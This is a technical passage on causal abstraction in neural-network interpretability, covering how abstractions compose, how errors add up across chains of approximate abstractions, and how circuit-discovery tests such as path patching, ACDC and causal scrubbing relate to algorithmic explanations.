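Lorenz and Tull prove that two broad kinds of abstraction compose. An *upward* abstraction translates particular interventions on the low-level model into high-level ones, such as "set $L_1$ and $L_2$ to 1 and 0" into "set $P$ to unequal". A *downward* abstraction translates a high-level question, such as what the answer would be for each way of setting $P$, into a question about the low-level model. Exact transformations are upward abstractions, and constructive abstractions are downward ones. Lorenz and Tull think the downward kind is probably more fundamental, partly because most of the specific definitions in the literature are versions of it.

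Lorenz and Tull use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they connect. They separate a causal model into a wiring diagram of boxes and a rule that assigns a specific function to each box. An abstraction is then a set of translation maps for which translating before any permitted piece of the diagram gives the same result as translating after it. If two sets of maps each meet this condition, then applying one after the other meets it too. Composition is therefore nearly automatic, and they say only that it is "straightforward to verify". The same definitions apply to quantum circuits, which are not in general causal models.

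If the links in a chain have a more specific form, the theorem does not guarantee that the whole chain has it. For example, Lorenz and Tull define an *iso-constructive* abstraction as a one-to-one recoding followed by a constructive abstraction. This is close to abstraction-under-translation, except that we must recode the inputs separately from the other variables. A chain of iso-constructive abstractions with matching interventions is an upward abstraction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is iso-constructive.

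They also show that every iso-constructive abstraction is a *strong causal abstraction*, an exact transformation that covers every way of setting the high-level variables other than the inputs. They leave open whether the converse holds. The example with five values seems to be a counterexample. To set $U$ to 1, we replace the function of $X$ with $2 + j$, and to set $V$ to 1, we replace it with $2i + 1$. The other settings work the same way, so every high-level intervention has a counterpart. But $X$ is the only variable in L that is not an input, and we can't split it into one group of variables for $U$ and another for $V$, because it has five values and 5 is prime.

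### Matching the functions as well

Lorenz and Tull define a stricter version of constructive abstraction, called *mechanism-level* causal abstraction, which also matches the variables' functions. Their main theorem is that whether a constructive abstraction meets this standard depends only on the grouping and the wiring. For a deterministic model such as a neural network, we start at the group for a high-level variable and trace its inputs backwards, stopping whenever we reach the group of a variable that the high-level function takes as an input. The abstraction qualifies if the trace never enters the group of any other high-level variable.

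The grouping for the network that compares two pairs of bits passes this test. Tracing back from the output, we reach neurons $M_1$ to $M_4$ and then the two comparers, where we stop. The function of $C$ therefore matches those four neurons and the output wired together. Under ordinary constructive abstraction we could ignore the second hidden layer, but the stricter version includes it as the way the network computes $C$. The stricter version still doesn't identify which neurons are components in Craver's sense, because it includes $M_3$ and $M_4$, which the network doesn't need for its answers.

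A constructive abstraction can fail the test if a group contains a neuron that its value map ignores. Suppose the group for a high-level variable $B$ has two neurons, one constant and one that copies another variable, $X$. The map for $B$ uses only the constant neuron, and nothing else in the network depends on the copy. The high-level model can then correctly treat $B$ as independent of $X$. But computing the low-level group requires $X$, so no arrangement of low-level functions matches the function of $B$. Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample with the same kind of hidden dependence.

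Mechanism-level abstractions chain by substitution. We replace each function in H with its arrangement of functions from K, then each of those with its arrangement from L. Lorenz and Tull show that one version of the definition can be stated using only the functions and the overall wiring, without mentioning interventions. The 99-voter example meets this definition, but they leave open whether every useful constructive abstraction does. Substitution also relies on every link being exact, and an algorithm that only approximately matches a network can introduce errors that later links pass on.

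## How errors add up across approximate abstractions

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly. The algorithm may predict the network's answer after most interchange interventions but not all, so researchers report how close the match is. When each level of abstraction closely but imperfectly matches the one below it, the match between the top and bottom levels can be much worse than the match between any two adjacent levels.

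### Three choices behind one score

To turn the equation for an exact transformation into a score, we have to decide how to measure the difference between two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, build a general score from these choices. In the notation used so far, it is

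$$e = \operatorname*{Agg}_{I \sim P}\; D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference, $P$ is the distribution from which we draw interventions, and Agg is a summary statistic such as the mean or the maximum. An *approximate abstraction* is one whose error $e$ is small enough for our purpose.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case. $D$ is 0 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 1 if they don't, $P$ picks pairs of inputs at random, and the statistic is the mean. IIA is 1 minus this error, so if the outputs match on 900 of 1,000 swaps, IIA is 0.9.

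An abstraction's measured error can depend on both how errors are aggregated and how interventions are sampled. An algorithm that fails on one intervention in a hundred has a mean error of 0.01 and a maximum error of 1. In an example of the effect of sampling from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a test swaps each high-level variable independently with probability $p$. With ten variables, $p = 0.1$ swaps one of them on average and $p = 0.5$ swaps five, which usually disturbs the network far more. A score of 0.95 at $p = 0.1$ therefore supports a weaker claim than the same score at $p = 0.5$.

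### Two links at 0.9

Let L be the network, K an algorithm proposed for it and H a simplification of K. We test 100 interventions. K gives the network's answer on 90 of them, and H gives K's answer on 90 of the same 100. H can differ from the network only where at least one link fails, because if L agrees with K and K agrees with H, then L agrees with H. The two links fail on at most 10 + 10 = 20 interventions, so

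$$e_{LH} \le e_{LK} + e_{KH}$$

and H matches the network on at least 80. "Good enough" is therefore not transitive. If we require an IIA of 0.9, both links pass, but the chain may not. Ten links at 0.9 guarantee nothing at all.

The chain does this badly only if the links fail on different interventions. If there are only two possible answers, H matches the network's answer when both links fail on the same intervention. The chain's IIA would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the links failed independently, and 1 if they failed on exactly the same ten interventions. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, make the same point with a chain whose first and last models are identical but whose middle model differs.

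### Scoring the second link on the wrong interventions

The first link translates each intervention $I$ on L into an intervention $\omega_1(I)$ on K. The bound assumes that we test the second link on these translated interventions, each as often as the first link produces it.

Suppose L is a network that adds two-digit numbers, and we want to explain the tens digit of its answers. K adds the two tens digits and any carry from the ones digits, while H adds only the tens digits. Each intervention replaces both ones digits in a problem with those from another problem.

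One team draws the ones digits evenly from 0 to 9 and finds that K matches the network 90% of the time. A second team compares H with K but uses only ones digits from 0 to 5. Only 5 + 5 then produces a carry, so H matches K on 35 of the 36 combinations, or 97%. If we add the two errors, H seems guaranteed to match the network at least 87% of the time.

But when the ones digits run from 0 to 9, 45 of the 100 combinations produce a carry, and H gets the tens digit wrong in all of them. H therefore matches K on only 55% of the first team's interventions. Although both teams reported their scores correctly, H would match the network at most 65% of the time, even if it were right every time K was wrong about the network.

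We can sometimes correct for the mismatch. If the first link produces each intervention at most twice as often as the second team tested it, the second link's error is at most twice what the team measured, so two links at 0.9 would guarantee 0.7 instead of 0.8. This doesn't help in the addition example, because the second team never tested most of the carries.

Asiaee uses a related correction for researchers who look for failures during a test and so sample some interventions more often than planned. The method multiplies each result by a weight, which is the intervention's intended probability divided by its actual probability. To keep the weights small, the researcher still draws a fixed share of interventions from the intended distribution. If that share is half, no weight exceeds 2. The same weighting method could adjust a second link's score to match the distribution of interventions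 that the first link produces.

Another option is the maximum error, which doesn't depend on how often each intervention occurs. But an algorithm that fails completely on one intervention in a thousand then gets the same score as one that fails completely on nine hundred.

### Why some measures add up and others do not

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, take this second approach. They argue that the error of a chain of abstractions should never exceed the sum of the errors at each step, since otherwise we would have to check every new simplification against the original model. Whether this holds also depends on how we measure the difference between two predictions.

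In their example, a model $M$ describes how two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The settings and the temperature all run from 1 to 100. A simpler model $M'$ leaves out the effect of the second air conditioner, and $M''$ leaves out the effect of the first as well. The models make these predictions when someone sets both air conditioners to 100:

| Predicted chance | $M$ | $M'$ | $M''$ |
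|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1% |
| Temperature of 4 or more | 17% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

(Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% where the table has 1%, but their formulas give about 1%.)

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a common way to compare two probability distributions, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome. It is 0.22 between $M$ and $M'$ and 0.39 between $M'$ and $M''$, which add up to 0.61, but it is 1.52 between $M$ and $M''$. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence across the whole chain can be arbitrarily large even when both links' divergences are arbitrarily small.

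We can see what goes wrong by splitting up the divergence for the whole chain:

$$\mathrm{KL}(M, M'') = \mathrm{KL}(M, M') + \sum_n M(n)\,\ln\frac{M'(n)}{M''(n)}$$

Here $M(n)$ is the probability that $M$ gives to temperature $n$. The first term is 0.22, so the sum is 1.30. The second link's divergence, 0.39, contains the same logarithms but weights them by $M'(n)$ instead of $M(n)$. Temperatures of 4 or more are about 100 times as likely under $M'$ as under $M''$. These temperatures are rare under $M'$, so they add only about 0.16 to the second link's divergence. They are five times as common under $M$, so they add about 0.77 to the sum. KL divergence therefore scores the second link on the cases that are common in the middle model rather than in the original, which was also the second team's mistake in the addition example.

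Rischel and Weichwald instead use the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It satisfies the *triangle inequality*, meaning that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. With this distance, the links have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the chain has an error of 0.37, which is within their sum of 0.42.

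*Total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, also obeys the triangle inequality. In this example, the event with the largest difference is a temperature above 1. The difference is 22 percentage points across one link, 16 across the other and 38 across the whole chain, so here the errors add up exactly.

Besides the triangle inequality, we need the translation from K to H not to magnify differences, because we measure the first link's error in K's variables and the chain's error in H's. The small network that compares two pairs of bits shows how the translation could magnify them. Its output $Y$ is 0.01 when the pairs disagree and zero or negative when they agree. Let K be a copy that returns 0 instead of 0.01. K is off by 0.01 on 8 of the 16 inputs, so its average error is 0.005. Let H be a model that always answers "agree".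 If we intervene only on the inputs, H matches K perfectly, because K's output is never positive. But H gives the wrong answer on half of the inputs, so the chain's error is 0.5, even though the links' errors are 0.005 and 0.

Rischel and Weichwald therefore also require that applying the same map to two distributions never increases the distance between them. Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation meet this requirement. KL divergence does too, and is unsuitable only because it violates the triangle inequality. The all-or-nothing comparison behind IIA satisfies the triangle inequality, and it meets the requirement about maps because identical outputs stay identical when the same map is applied to both.

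### Causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues define *causal abstraction error* (CAE) as the mean difference between two models' states over randomly chosen interventions. They prove that a chain's CAE is at most the sum of its links' CAEs if we measure the difference by total variation and the distributions of interventions are compatible. If the first link is exact, the chain's error equals the second link's. When every model gives one definite answer, total variation is 0 for matching answers and 1 for different ones, so the argument about two links at 0.9 is a special case of the upper bound.

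When we draw interventions on the low-level model, "compatible" means the same as in the addition example. The second link's test must use the interventions that the first link produces, in the same proportions. It is easy to break this condition by accident. The left comparer in the small network has three ordinary states, one meaning "equal" and two meaning "unequal". If one team tests the three states equally often, "unequal" comes up two-thirds of the time. If a second team tests the algorithm's two values equally often, "unequal" comes up only half the time. The proportions differ, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two teams' scores.

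Méloux and colleagues' experiments examine whether CAE and more than thirty other metrics can distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones, but they do not test the bound. The ten simulated systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, and a transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training. The researchers also build six small model pairs, each pair containing a deliberate error. CAE detects all six errors, while IIA detects two.

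That comparison is weaker evidence against IIA than it looks. In one of the pairs, the low-level model computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The supposedly wrong explanation computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \frac{2}{3}m + 3$. If we copy $m$ from a run with $x = 5$, it is 10 in the first model and 15 in the second, and both return 13, so IIA finds no error. CAE finds one because it sets $m$ to the same number in both models, and if that number is 6, they return 9 and 7. But this is an error only if $m$ has to translate to itself. If we multiply the low-level $m$ by 1.5 when we translate it, the second model becomes an exact abstraction of the first.

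In another pair, IIA misses a real danger. In the explanation, $Y$ copies $m$, but the low-level model also turns $Y$ on when two other variables, $a$ and $b$, differ. In ordinary runs $a$ and $b$ never differ, and the alignment puts both in its leftover group. CAE detects this route because it also randomizes the leftover variables and checks that nothing happens.

This goes beyond constructive abstraction, which doesn't cover interventions on the leftover group. It would count against the three-gate algorithm for the small network, since changing the leftover neuron $M_1$ can change the answer. Méloux and colleagues let researchers exempt such neurons by declaring them internal steps of the computation. CAE therefore depends on a judgement about which leftover variables should matter, as well as on the three choices behind every score.

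Any average can hide rare failures. Méloux and colleagues find that about 30 interventions expose most of their incorrect explanations, but if an explanation fails on a share $p$ of interventions, the number needed to expose it is proportional to $1/p$. A second team could easily miss a failure that is rare in its own tests but common among the interventions that the first link produces.

### A chain of causes inside one model

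Zennaro and colleagues also prove that when abstractions are applied in succession, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, with error measured by Jensen-Shannon distance. Méloux and colleagues write that the way these earlier measures treat randomness prevents valid abstractions from composing, which seems to contradict the proof. They may be thinking of another result in Zennaro and colleagues' paper, which concerns successive causes within a single model, not successive descriptions of a system.

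Suppose that in the low-level model X is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. Y copies X, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ. In the high-level model Y also copies X, but Z is just another fair coin flip. We can test the high-level model one step at a time:

| We set | We compare | Low-level model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | equal to X | equal to X |
| Y | Z | 1 half of the time | 1 half of the time |
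| X | Z | always 0 | 1 half of the time |

The steps from X to Y and from Y to Z have no error, but the effect of X on Z is wrong because X also affects Z directly. The counterexample in Zennaro and colleagues has the same structure. They also show that a model can be right about the effect of setting each of two variables separately but wrong about the effect of setting both at once.

The example doesn't contradict the bound on chains of descriptions, because it involves only one abstraction. That abstraction was not exact, since an exact transformation has to get every variable right after each intervention, including Z after we set X. The result matters for transformers because the residual stream lets an early head affect a late one directly. After confirming an algorithm's account of how early heads affect middle ones and how middle heads affect late ones, a researcher still has to test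 how the early heads affect the late ones.

### Links that hold on different inputs

An average also doesn't show which inputs an abstraction fails on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* introduces a method for finding them. The method connects two inputs if swapping activations between them, in either direction, gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It then looks for large groups, or *buckets*, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and trains a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

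In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google language model, was given a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the bucket where the hypothesis worked contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. IIA was 90% when the test included only those four positions. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out inputs with an IIA of 98%.

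In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language people speak in a given city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores are weak evidence because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so even a subspace with no effect on the answer would score highly.

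The Gemma result shows how a chain of abstractions could fail completely even though each link works well on some questions. The positional algorithm describes the network well for statements at the ends of the list. Suppose someone replaces it with a simpler algorithm that matches it only for statements in the middle. The simpler algorithm may then not describe the network correctly on any question.

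If researchers report where each link holds, as well as how often, others can check whether the two regions overlap. Two links that each hold on 90% of inputs must both hold on at least 80%, but links that hold on 40% and 60% may never hold on the same input. The chain is exact wherever both links are exact. However, up to 2% of the pairs in a bucket may fail. If the overlap contains a tenth of the bucket's inputs, it contains only about 1% of the bucket's pairs, so every pair in the overlap could fail. It is therefore safer to test the chain again on the overlap.

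None of these papers measures a chain of three or more descriptions of a trained network, scoring both each link and the whole chain. *Bucketing the Good Apples* comes close with a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate a logical formula. The researchers start with a hypothesis that contains only the final answer and add intermediate variables in two rounds, but they test each hypothesis against the network, not against the next hypothesis. Méloux and colleagues score every pair among three descriptions of the MOS 6502, a computer processor: its transistors, its logic gates and its instructions. But they study a simulation of a chip that engineers designed, all three descriptions use the same registers, and the paper doesn't compare the error across both steps with the sum of the errors from each step.

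Measuring the error of such a chain in a trained network would not require new theory. A researcher could run the same interventions on the network and on two algorithms, one a simplification of the other, and record all three outputs each time. The chain's error cannot exceed the sum of the links' errors. The experiment would show how often both links fail on the same interventions, and so how far below that limit the errors of real chains tend to be.

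## Two meanings of "circuit": a part of the network and an algorithm it implements

Every link in the chains above joined two descriptions of one system. Researchers who study language models often begin differently, by ablating most of the network and checking that the remaining part still produces some behaviour. They then work out what that part is doing. They call the part itself a "circuit", but the word can also mean a description of the algorithm that the part carries out.

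The two meanings were close at first. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a research programme, set out by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2020, that treated networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Every node in such a circuit stands for something a person can name. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles, in which some units detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks that there are four right angles. Listing these units and their connections more or less states the algorithm.

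*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) also uses the word "circuit", but for a graph with different nodes. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour, and the nodes are components such as attention heads. A head's location, such as layer 9, is known in advance, but researchers have to study the head to learn what it does, so a list of heads doesn't specify the algorithm they implement.

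### The heads that complete the name

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads behind prompts like "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to". They worked backwards from the output using *path patching*. This replaces what one head sends directly to another part of the network with what it would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Anna" then falls sharply, the connection matters. They sorted the heads they found into seven classes:

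| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "Tom" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 2 | Attend from the second "Tom" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction Heads | 2 | Do the same job by attending to the word after the first "Tom" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "Tom" |
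| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Copy "Anna" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Mostly copy "Anna" if the Name Mover Heads are missing |

(The paper gives the total as 26, three more than these counts add up to.)

The paper also gives an algorithm with three steps: find all the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Ten of the subgraph's 26 heads, the negative and backup ones, don't correspond to any of these steps. The 26 heads also can't run the algorithm on their own. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks intact in their tests, and when they removed all of these blocks except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

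They tested the subgraph by replacing every other head's output with an average. They measured performance by the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated name, which is 3.56 on average for the whole model. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The paper uses three tests:

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. It scores about 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance.
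- *Completeness* asks whether the circuit and the model still perform alike after we remove the same heads from both.
- *Minimality* asks whether each head makes a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Every head changes performance by at least 1% of the original score.

Completeness is necessary because a circuit can be faithful even when it omits part of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A proposed circuit containing only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the proposed circuit and the network, the proposed circuit is empty, while the network still works using the other copy.

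The GPT-2 circuit passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but failed when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap between the circuit's score and the model's as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as big as the gap between the working model and one with no preference for either name. They also tried a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, but the naive circuit failed the completeness test much more easily.

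Unlike these tests, a further experiment in the paper checks the three-step algorithm. If the model works by removing repeated names, it should make more errors when both names appear twice, as in "Anna and Tom reached the office. Anna made some tea. Tom handed a letter to". On such prompts, the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "Tom" instead. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition. But the algorithm would have removed both names and had none left to output. The model still scored the right name higher 77% of the time, so it must be using something that the algorithm leaves out.

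### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of research into steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the network, and then run many patching experiments to remove the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. The paper's program, ACDC, automates the experiments. It works backwards from the output to the input, replacing the activation at each connection with one from a prompt that lacks the behaviour. If the replacement changes the network's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

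One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC outputs only a list of connections, not the algorithm they implement. Conmy and colleagues treat explaining what the components do as a separate, later step, so they use "circuit" to mean the subgraph.

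ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every connection it tests, and faster methods have since appeared. Barez and colleagues describe edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. Other methods use training to learn which connections they can remove. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to remove connections. A single agent found circuits for twelve behaviours and also worked on behaviours outside its training, without a new search for each.

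Researchers now look for circuits for single prompts as well as for whole tasks, sometimes in replacement models whose nodes are features. They usually score a circuit on *necessity*, the share of performance the network loses when we ablate the circuit, and *sufficiency*, the share that remains when we ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of components of the same size. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Benchmarks such as MIB combine scores from many tasks to compare search methods. A high score on either measure doesn't show what algorithm the circuit carries out.

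### Dropping a variable and deleting a part

Suppose part of a network computes $Z = Y_1 + Y_2$, where $Y_1 = x$ and $Y_2 = 0.1x$. Since $Y_1$ does most of the work, we might want an account of $Z$ that leaves out $Y_2$. As with neuron $M_1$ in the small network that compares two pairs of bits, dropping $Y_2$ from the description and ablating it to zero give different results:

$$\text{dropped: } Z = Y_1 + 0.1x \qquad\qquad \text{ablated: } Z = Y_1$$

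The first formula keeps the influence of $Y_2$ and the second removes it. The difference also shows up when we intervene on $Y_1$. If $x$ is 10 and we set $Y_1$ to 20, the network gives 21. The description without $Y_2$ also gives 21, but the ablated network gives 20.

Dropping a variable produces an abstraction of the network, but deleting the computation behind it does not. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list by passing along it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They drop the variables that record each comparison, but the program still makes the comparisons as part of the functions that determine the list's next state. Deleting the comparisons would stop the program from sorting the list.

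Researchers find a circuit subgraph by ablation. The subgraph describes what some parts of the network do when researchers hold the others at chosen values.

### What replaces the missing part

The score of a circuit can depend heavily on those chosen values. Suppose $x$ is 10 half of the time and 20 the other half, and the proposed circuit contains $Y_1$ but not $Y_2$:

| Treatment of $Y_2$ | $Z$ when $x = 10$ | $Z$ when $x = 20$ | Average error |
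|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, or dropped from the description | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 10 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Set to its average, 1.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| Taken from the other input | 12 | 21 | 1 |

The circuit is the same in the last three rows, but its average error ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Sufficiency also depends on the replacement. If $Z$ is the score for the right answer, the network's average score is 16.5. Setting $Y_2$ to zero lowers the average to 15, for a sufficiency of 91%. The other two replacements leave the average at 16.5, for a sufficiency of 100%, although both give the wrong $Z$ for both inputs. Their errors cancel out because sufficiency compares averages. The faithfulness test for the GPT-2 circuit also averages over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so it could hide errors in the same way.

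The choice also matters in real experiments. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the heads' average output, so they used averages instead. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept some of the information the task requires, such as the fact that one name appears twice, so they averaged over prompts with the same sentence template but three different names. As a result, a head that only indicates that the next word should be a name can be left out of the circuit, because its average output still carries that information.

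Conmy and colleagues found the opposite with zeros in two tiny transformers whose weights came from a compiler. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with ones from altered inputs, but when it used zeros, it recovered the correct circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero. The researchers conclude that all three search methods they tried are very sensitive to the choice of altered inputs.

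Using zeros as replacement values also caused problems in a control experiment on networks with reset weights, which should contain no circuit. Two of the three methods still made progress on these networks with zeros, and one of them also made some progress with altered inputs. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that those methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without the replacement values, and a circuit that scores well under several kinds of replacement deserves more trust.

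### What a successful circuit test establishes

Geiger and colleagues fit circuit analysis into the theory of causal abstraction. They show that a successful test of a circuit verifies a high-level model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch. When the switch is off, the model's output is the intact network's output. When the switch is on, the model's output is the behaviour that the circuit should preserve, and the output is undefined for inputs outside that behaviour.

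The map $\tau$ copies the input and output. It sets the switch to "off" only if the parts that would lose connections in the ablation have their normal values for that input. The map $\omega$ leaves interventions on the input unchanged and translates the ablation as "turn the switch on". Under these maps, the three-variable model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the circuit preserves the behaviour.

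This is a real abstraction, but it has no variables for the steps inside the circuit, so it leaves open which algorithm the circuit implements. For example, the small network that compares two pairs of bits, $a$ and $b$ with $c$ and $d$, is still a perfectly faithful circuit without its idle neurons $M_3$ and $M_4$. The algorithm described earlier checks whether $a$ matches $b$ and whether $c$ matches $d$, and then compares the results. Another algorithm checks whether $a$ matches $c$ and whether $b$ matches $d$, and then compares those results. The two algorithms always give the same answer, since both amount to checking whether the number of 1s is even.

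The circuit test gives the same result for both algorithms, but this network doesn't implement the second one. All eight hidden neurons are zero on both the input (00, 00) and the input (11, 00). Yet $a$ matches $c$ only in the first input, so no map from the hidden neurons could recover whether $a$ matches $c$.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does use a hypothesis about the steps inside. It relies on the idea that if a part of the network only registers one fact about the input, we can replace its activations with those from any other input for which that fact is the same. The procedure is roughly as follows:

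1. Rewrite the network as a tree, copying nodes so that every path from input to output has its own.
2. Choose a base input and work out the value of every variable in the hypothesis.
3. Go back through the tree. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, draw another input that gives the corresponding variable the same value, and use that input for the part. For parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use any random input.
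4. Repeat this for many base inputs and compare the network's average output with its normal average.

We can try the replacement step on the four-bit network, treating each comparer as one part. Under the hypothesis, the left comparer registers "equal" for the base input 11, 01, and the right one registers "unequal". We can therefore replace the left comparer's activations with those from an input that begins with 00, and the right comparer's with those from an input that ends with 10. The right neurons change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but the network still outputs "disagree", as the hypothesis predicts.

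An interchange intervention could also change the left comparer to "unequal" and check that the answer becomes "agree". Causal scrubbing never does this, because it only makes replacements that leave the hypothesis's variables unchanged. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe it using the same three-variable model as other circuit tests, with a switch for whether the network has been scrubbed. The hypothesis determines which inputs can be swapped, but the test doesn't intervene on the hypothesis's variables, so it doesn't show that interventions at the two levels match.

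Scrubbing is stricter than other tests in one respect. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed D. If we intervene on this network directly, D can depend on at most two different inputs. The tree has three separate paths from A to D, so scrubbing can give each path a different input and may expose failures that the other tests miss. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

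On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors compare causal scrubbing with two other tests. One is the interchange test that Geiger and colleagues use, which compares only the final outputs of the network and the algorithm. The other is *locally consistent abstraction*, which learns explicit maps from activations to the hypothesis's variables and checks one step of the computation at a time. Each test accepts some explanations that another rejects:

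| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange test | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variable stores everything it receives | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The network's output is constant, and the explanation invents steps before it | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| The network averages two identical copies of a computation, and the explanation mentions one | rejects | rejects | often accepts |

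The first explanation passes scrubbing because it treats all information as relevant, so nothing can be replaced. A test that checks only the output will miss the invented steps in the second explanation. The third explanation describes each step of the single copy correctly, so checking one step at a time may reveal no error.

The tests can also give different error sizes. If a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation uses 32-bit numbers, each step of the explanation is almost exactly right. But the motion is chaotic, so small errors grow, and after a long enough run the two outputs are very different.

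An explanation that satisfies the full definition of causal abstraction, which checks every variable, also passes the interchange and local tests. Erik and co-authors think passing any one test probably guarantees nothing about the others, although they have not written out a counterexample for every pair. A report that an explanation "passed" therefore means little unless it names the test.

### From the circuit to the network

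Suppose a team finds a circuit for some behaviour and then finds an algorithm that is an exact abstraction of the circuit. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. The circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. The algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit.
3. Therefore the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

This argument does not join two abstractions, because its first premise is not an abstraction of the right kind. The first premise is that the network's outputs survive when we ablate everything outside the circuit, but the circuit is a part of the network, not a coarser description of the whole. The second premise is about interventions on the *ablated* network, and the intact network may respond to them differently.

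The variables $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are enough for a counterexample. Let the network answer "high" if $Z$ is above 11.5 and "low" otherwise. It answers "low" when $x$ is 10 and "high" when $x$ is 20. With $Y_2$ set to zero, $Z$ is 10 or 20 and the answers are the same, so $Y_1$ is a faithful circuit. The proposed algorithm looks only at $Y_1$, and answers "high" if it is 20 and "low" if it is 10. We can test it with all four interchange interventions on $Y_1$:

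| Base input | $Y_1$ taken from | Algorithm | Circuit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | low | low ($Z = 10$) | low ($Z = 11$) |
| 10 | 20 | high | high ($Z = 20$) | high ($Z = 21$) |
| 20 | 10 | low | low ($Z = 10$) | high ($Z = 12$) |
| 20 | 20 | high | high ($Z = 20$) | high ($Z = 22$) |

The algorithm matches the circuit every time, but it does not match the network in the third row. There $Y_2$ still contributes 2 from the base input, which is enough to keep $Z$ above 11.5.

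The naive 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small has the same problem. It reproduced the model's performance almost perfectly, but when Wang and colleagues removed the same classes of heads from both, the whole model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did. An algorithm that correctly predicted how these removals affect the circuit would be wrong about the model.

The most direct repair is to test the algorithm on the intact network, making every intervention the algorithm covers while the parts outside the circuit run as usual. Alternatively, the team could show that the circuit and the network respond alike to those interventions as well as to ordinary inputs. The error between the algorithm and the network is then at most the sum of the errors in the two steps. In the table, the circuit matches the network on three of the four interventions and the algorithm matches the circuit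 on all four, so the algorithm must match the network on at least three. The completeness test partly does this, since it compares the circuit and the network after heads are removed. But an algorithm also predicts what happens when a variable takes a different value, and removing heads doesn't test that.

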